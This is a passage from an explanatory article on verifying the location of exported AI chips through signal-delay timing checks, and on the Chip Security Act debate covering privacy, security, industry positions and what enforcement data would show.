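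200,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and the network equipment and the chip take time to respond. These delays, and any the owner adds, can only make a chip look further away than it is, since the owner can't make the signal travel faster.

Each millisecond of delay in a chip's response adds 100 kilometres to its possible distance from the server. This is usually accurate enough to identify a region, sometimes a country, but not a building. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometres from Singapore, and Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000. If a chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server, so it can't be in Hainan. Even if the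 signal travelled by radio at almost the full speed of light, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres, which still rules out Hainan.

Location checks are harder near China's borders. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a local server within 1.4 milliseconds. Ordinary delays could make it fail the test. Using several servers helps, because the chip must be within the permitted distance of all of them.

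Timing alone doesn't show which chip replied, so each chip needs its own secret key, stored so that nobody can copy it. Otherwise a different machine near the server could answer for a chip in China. The random number prevents the owner from preparing a reply in advance. The vendor also needs a record of each chip's key and buyer, and it must protect the servers and the software on the chip from tampering.

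A missing reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may be in China but may also be broken, in storage or on a network without internet access. A reply shows only where the chip was at that moment, so the checks would have to continue for as long as the chip is useful. The checks also can't detect remote use, because a chip in Malaysia gives the same reply whoever is renting it.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

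US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported or change hands abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether someone has diverted the chip illegally.

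The department could choose something other than signal delay. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include inspections, statements from companies, and signals that a chip sends when it comes online. Statements would be the weakest option because a smuggler could lie. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, points out that the March text calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so a company could prepare for them.

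The act covers only chips abroad, so it would not help find private clusters in the United States. It would cover chips exported before the requirement starts only if someone transferred them later.

By early December 2026 the act was part of the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. That day, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote within the week. Congress had not passed the bill as of 9 December, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

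The same bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban could make smuggling more profitable. After the US restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, traders sold over $1 billion of smuggled chips in about three months, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling. It can help honest owners prove where their chips are, but smugglers have no reason to use it.

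The industry disagrees about whether compulsory checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review interview, reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, that the company could implement the checks. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine.

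### The case for compulsory checks, and the objections

Supporters of location checks argue that the government knows too little about smuggling to stop it. CNAS calculates that smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases were more than double the annual export-enforcement budget of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The checks would show officials which chips had gone missing and who exported them, so a small agency could concentrate on the most suspicious buyers. Unlike most proposals for cluster reporting, checks that measure signal delay would not depend on the owner's honesty.

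Owners may object on privacy grounds, since regular replies from every chip could reveal where a company keeps its hardware and when it opens or expands a cluster. Checks by signal delay can limit this, because the server needs only the chip's identity and the time its reply took, not information about what the chip is computing. But the records would still show roughly how many chips a company had in each region, so the vendor or government would have to keep them confidential.

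Security is a more serious concern. Any software that answers messages from outside gives attackers another way in, and many AI clusters restrict outside connections for this reason. A separate machine inside the data centre could pass the messages on, though this would add some delay. Customers may also fear that a government could use the same channel to switch off their chips. A timing check can't do that by itself, but the fear would be harder to dismiss under the stricter bill Foster plans for 2027, which would require chips to have a valid licence before they could connect.

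Chipmakers also worry that location checks will drive foreign customers to other suppliers. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which develop location technology and would profit from selling it, argue in a letter to Congress that reliable checks would speed up export approvals and open new markets. NBC reported the letter, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed the report. The companies' argument is more convincing for countries where US officials now hesitate to approve exports than for customers who can already buy freely.

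### Who would see the results

Location checks would produce much better data on exported chips than any current estimate, but outside researchers probably wouldn't see it. The vendor or a contractor would run the servers, and the Commerce Department would use the results for enforcement. Publishing the detailed records could show smugglers which chips officials were looking for.

The government could still publish totals without naming companies. Suppose vendors had exported 100,000 chips to a country, and 96,000 responded to location checks from there, 1,000 responded from elsewhere and 3,000 did not respond. Researchers would know that at most 4,000 were outside the country, and Epoch AI would no longer have to use a detection rate for tax evasion to estimate smuggling.
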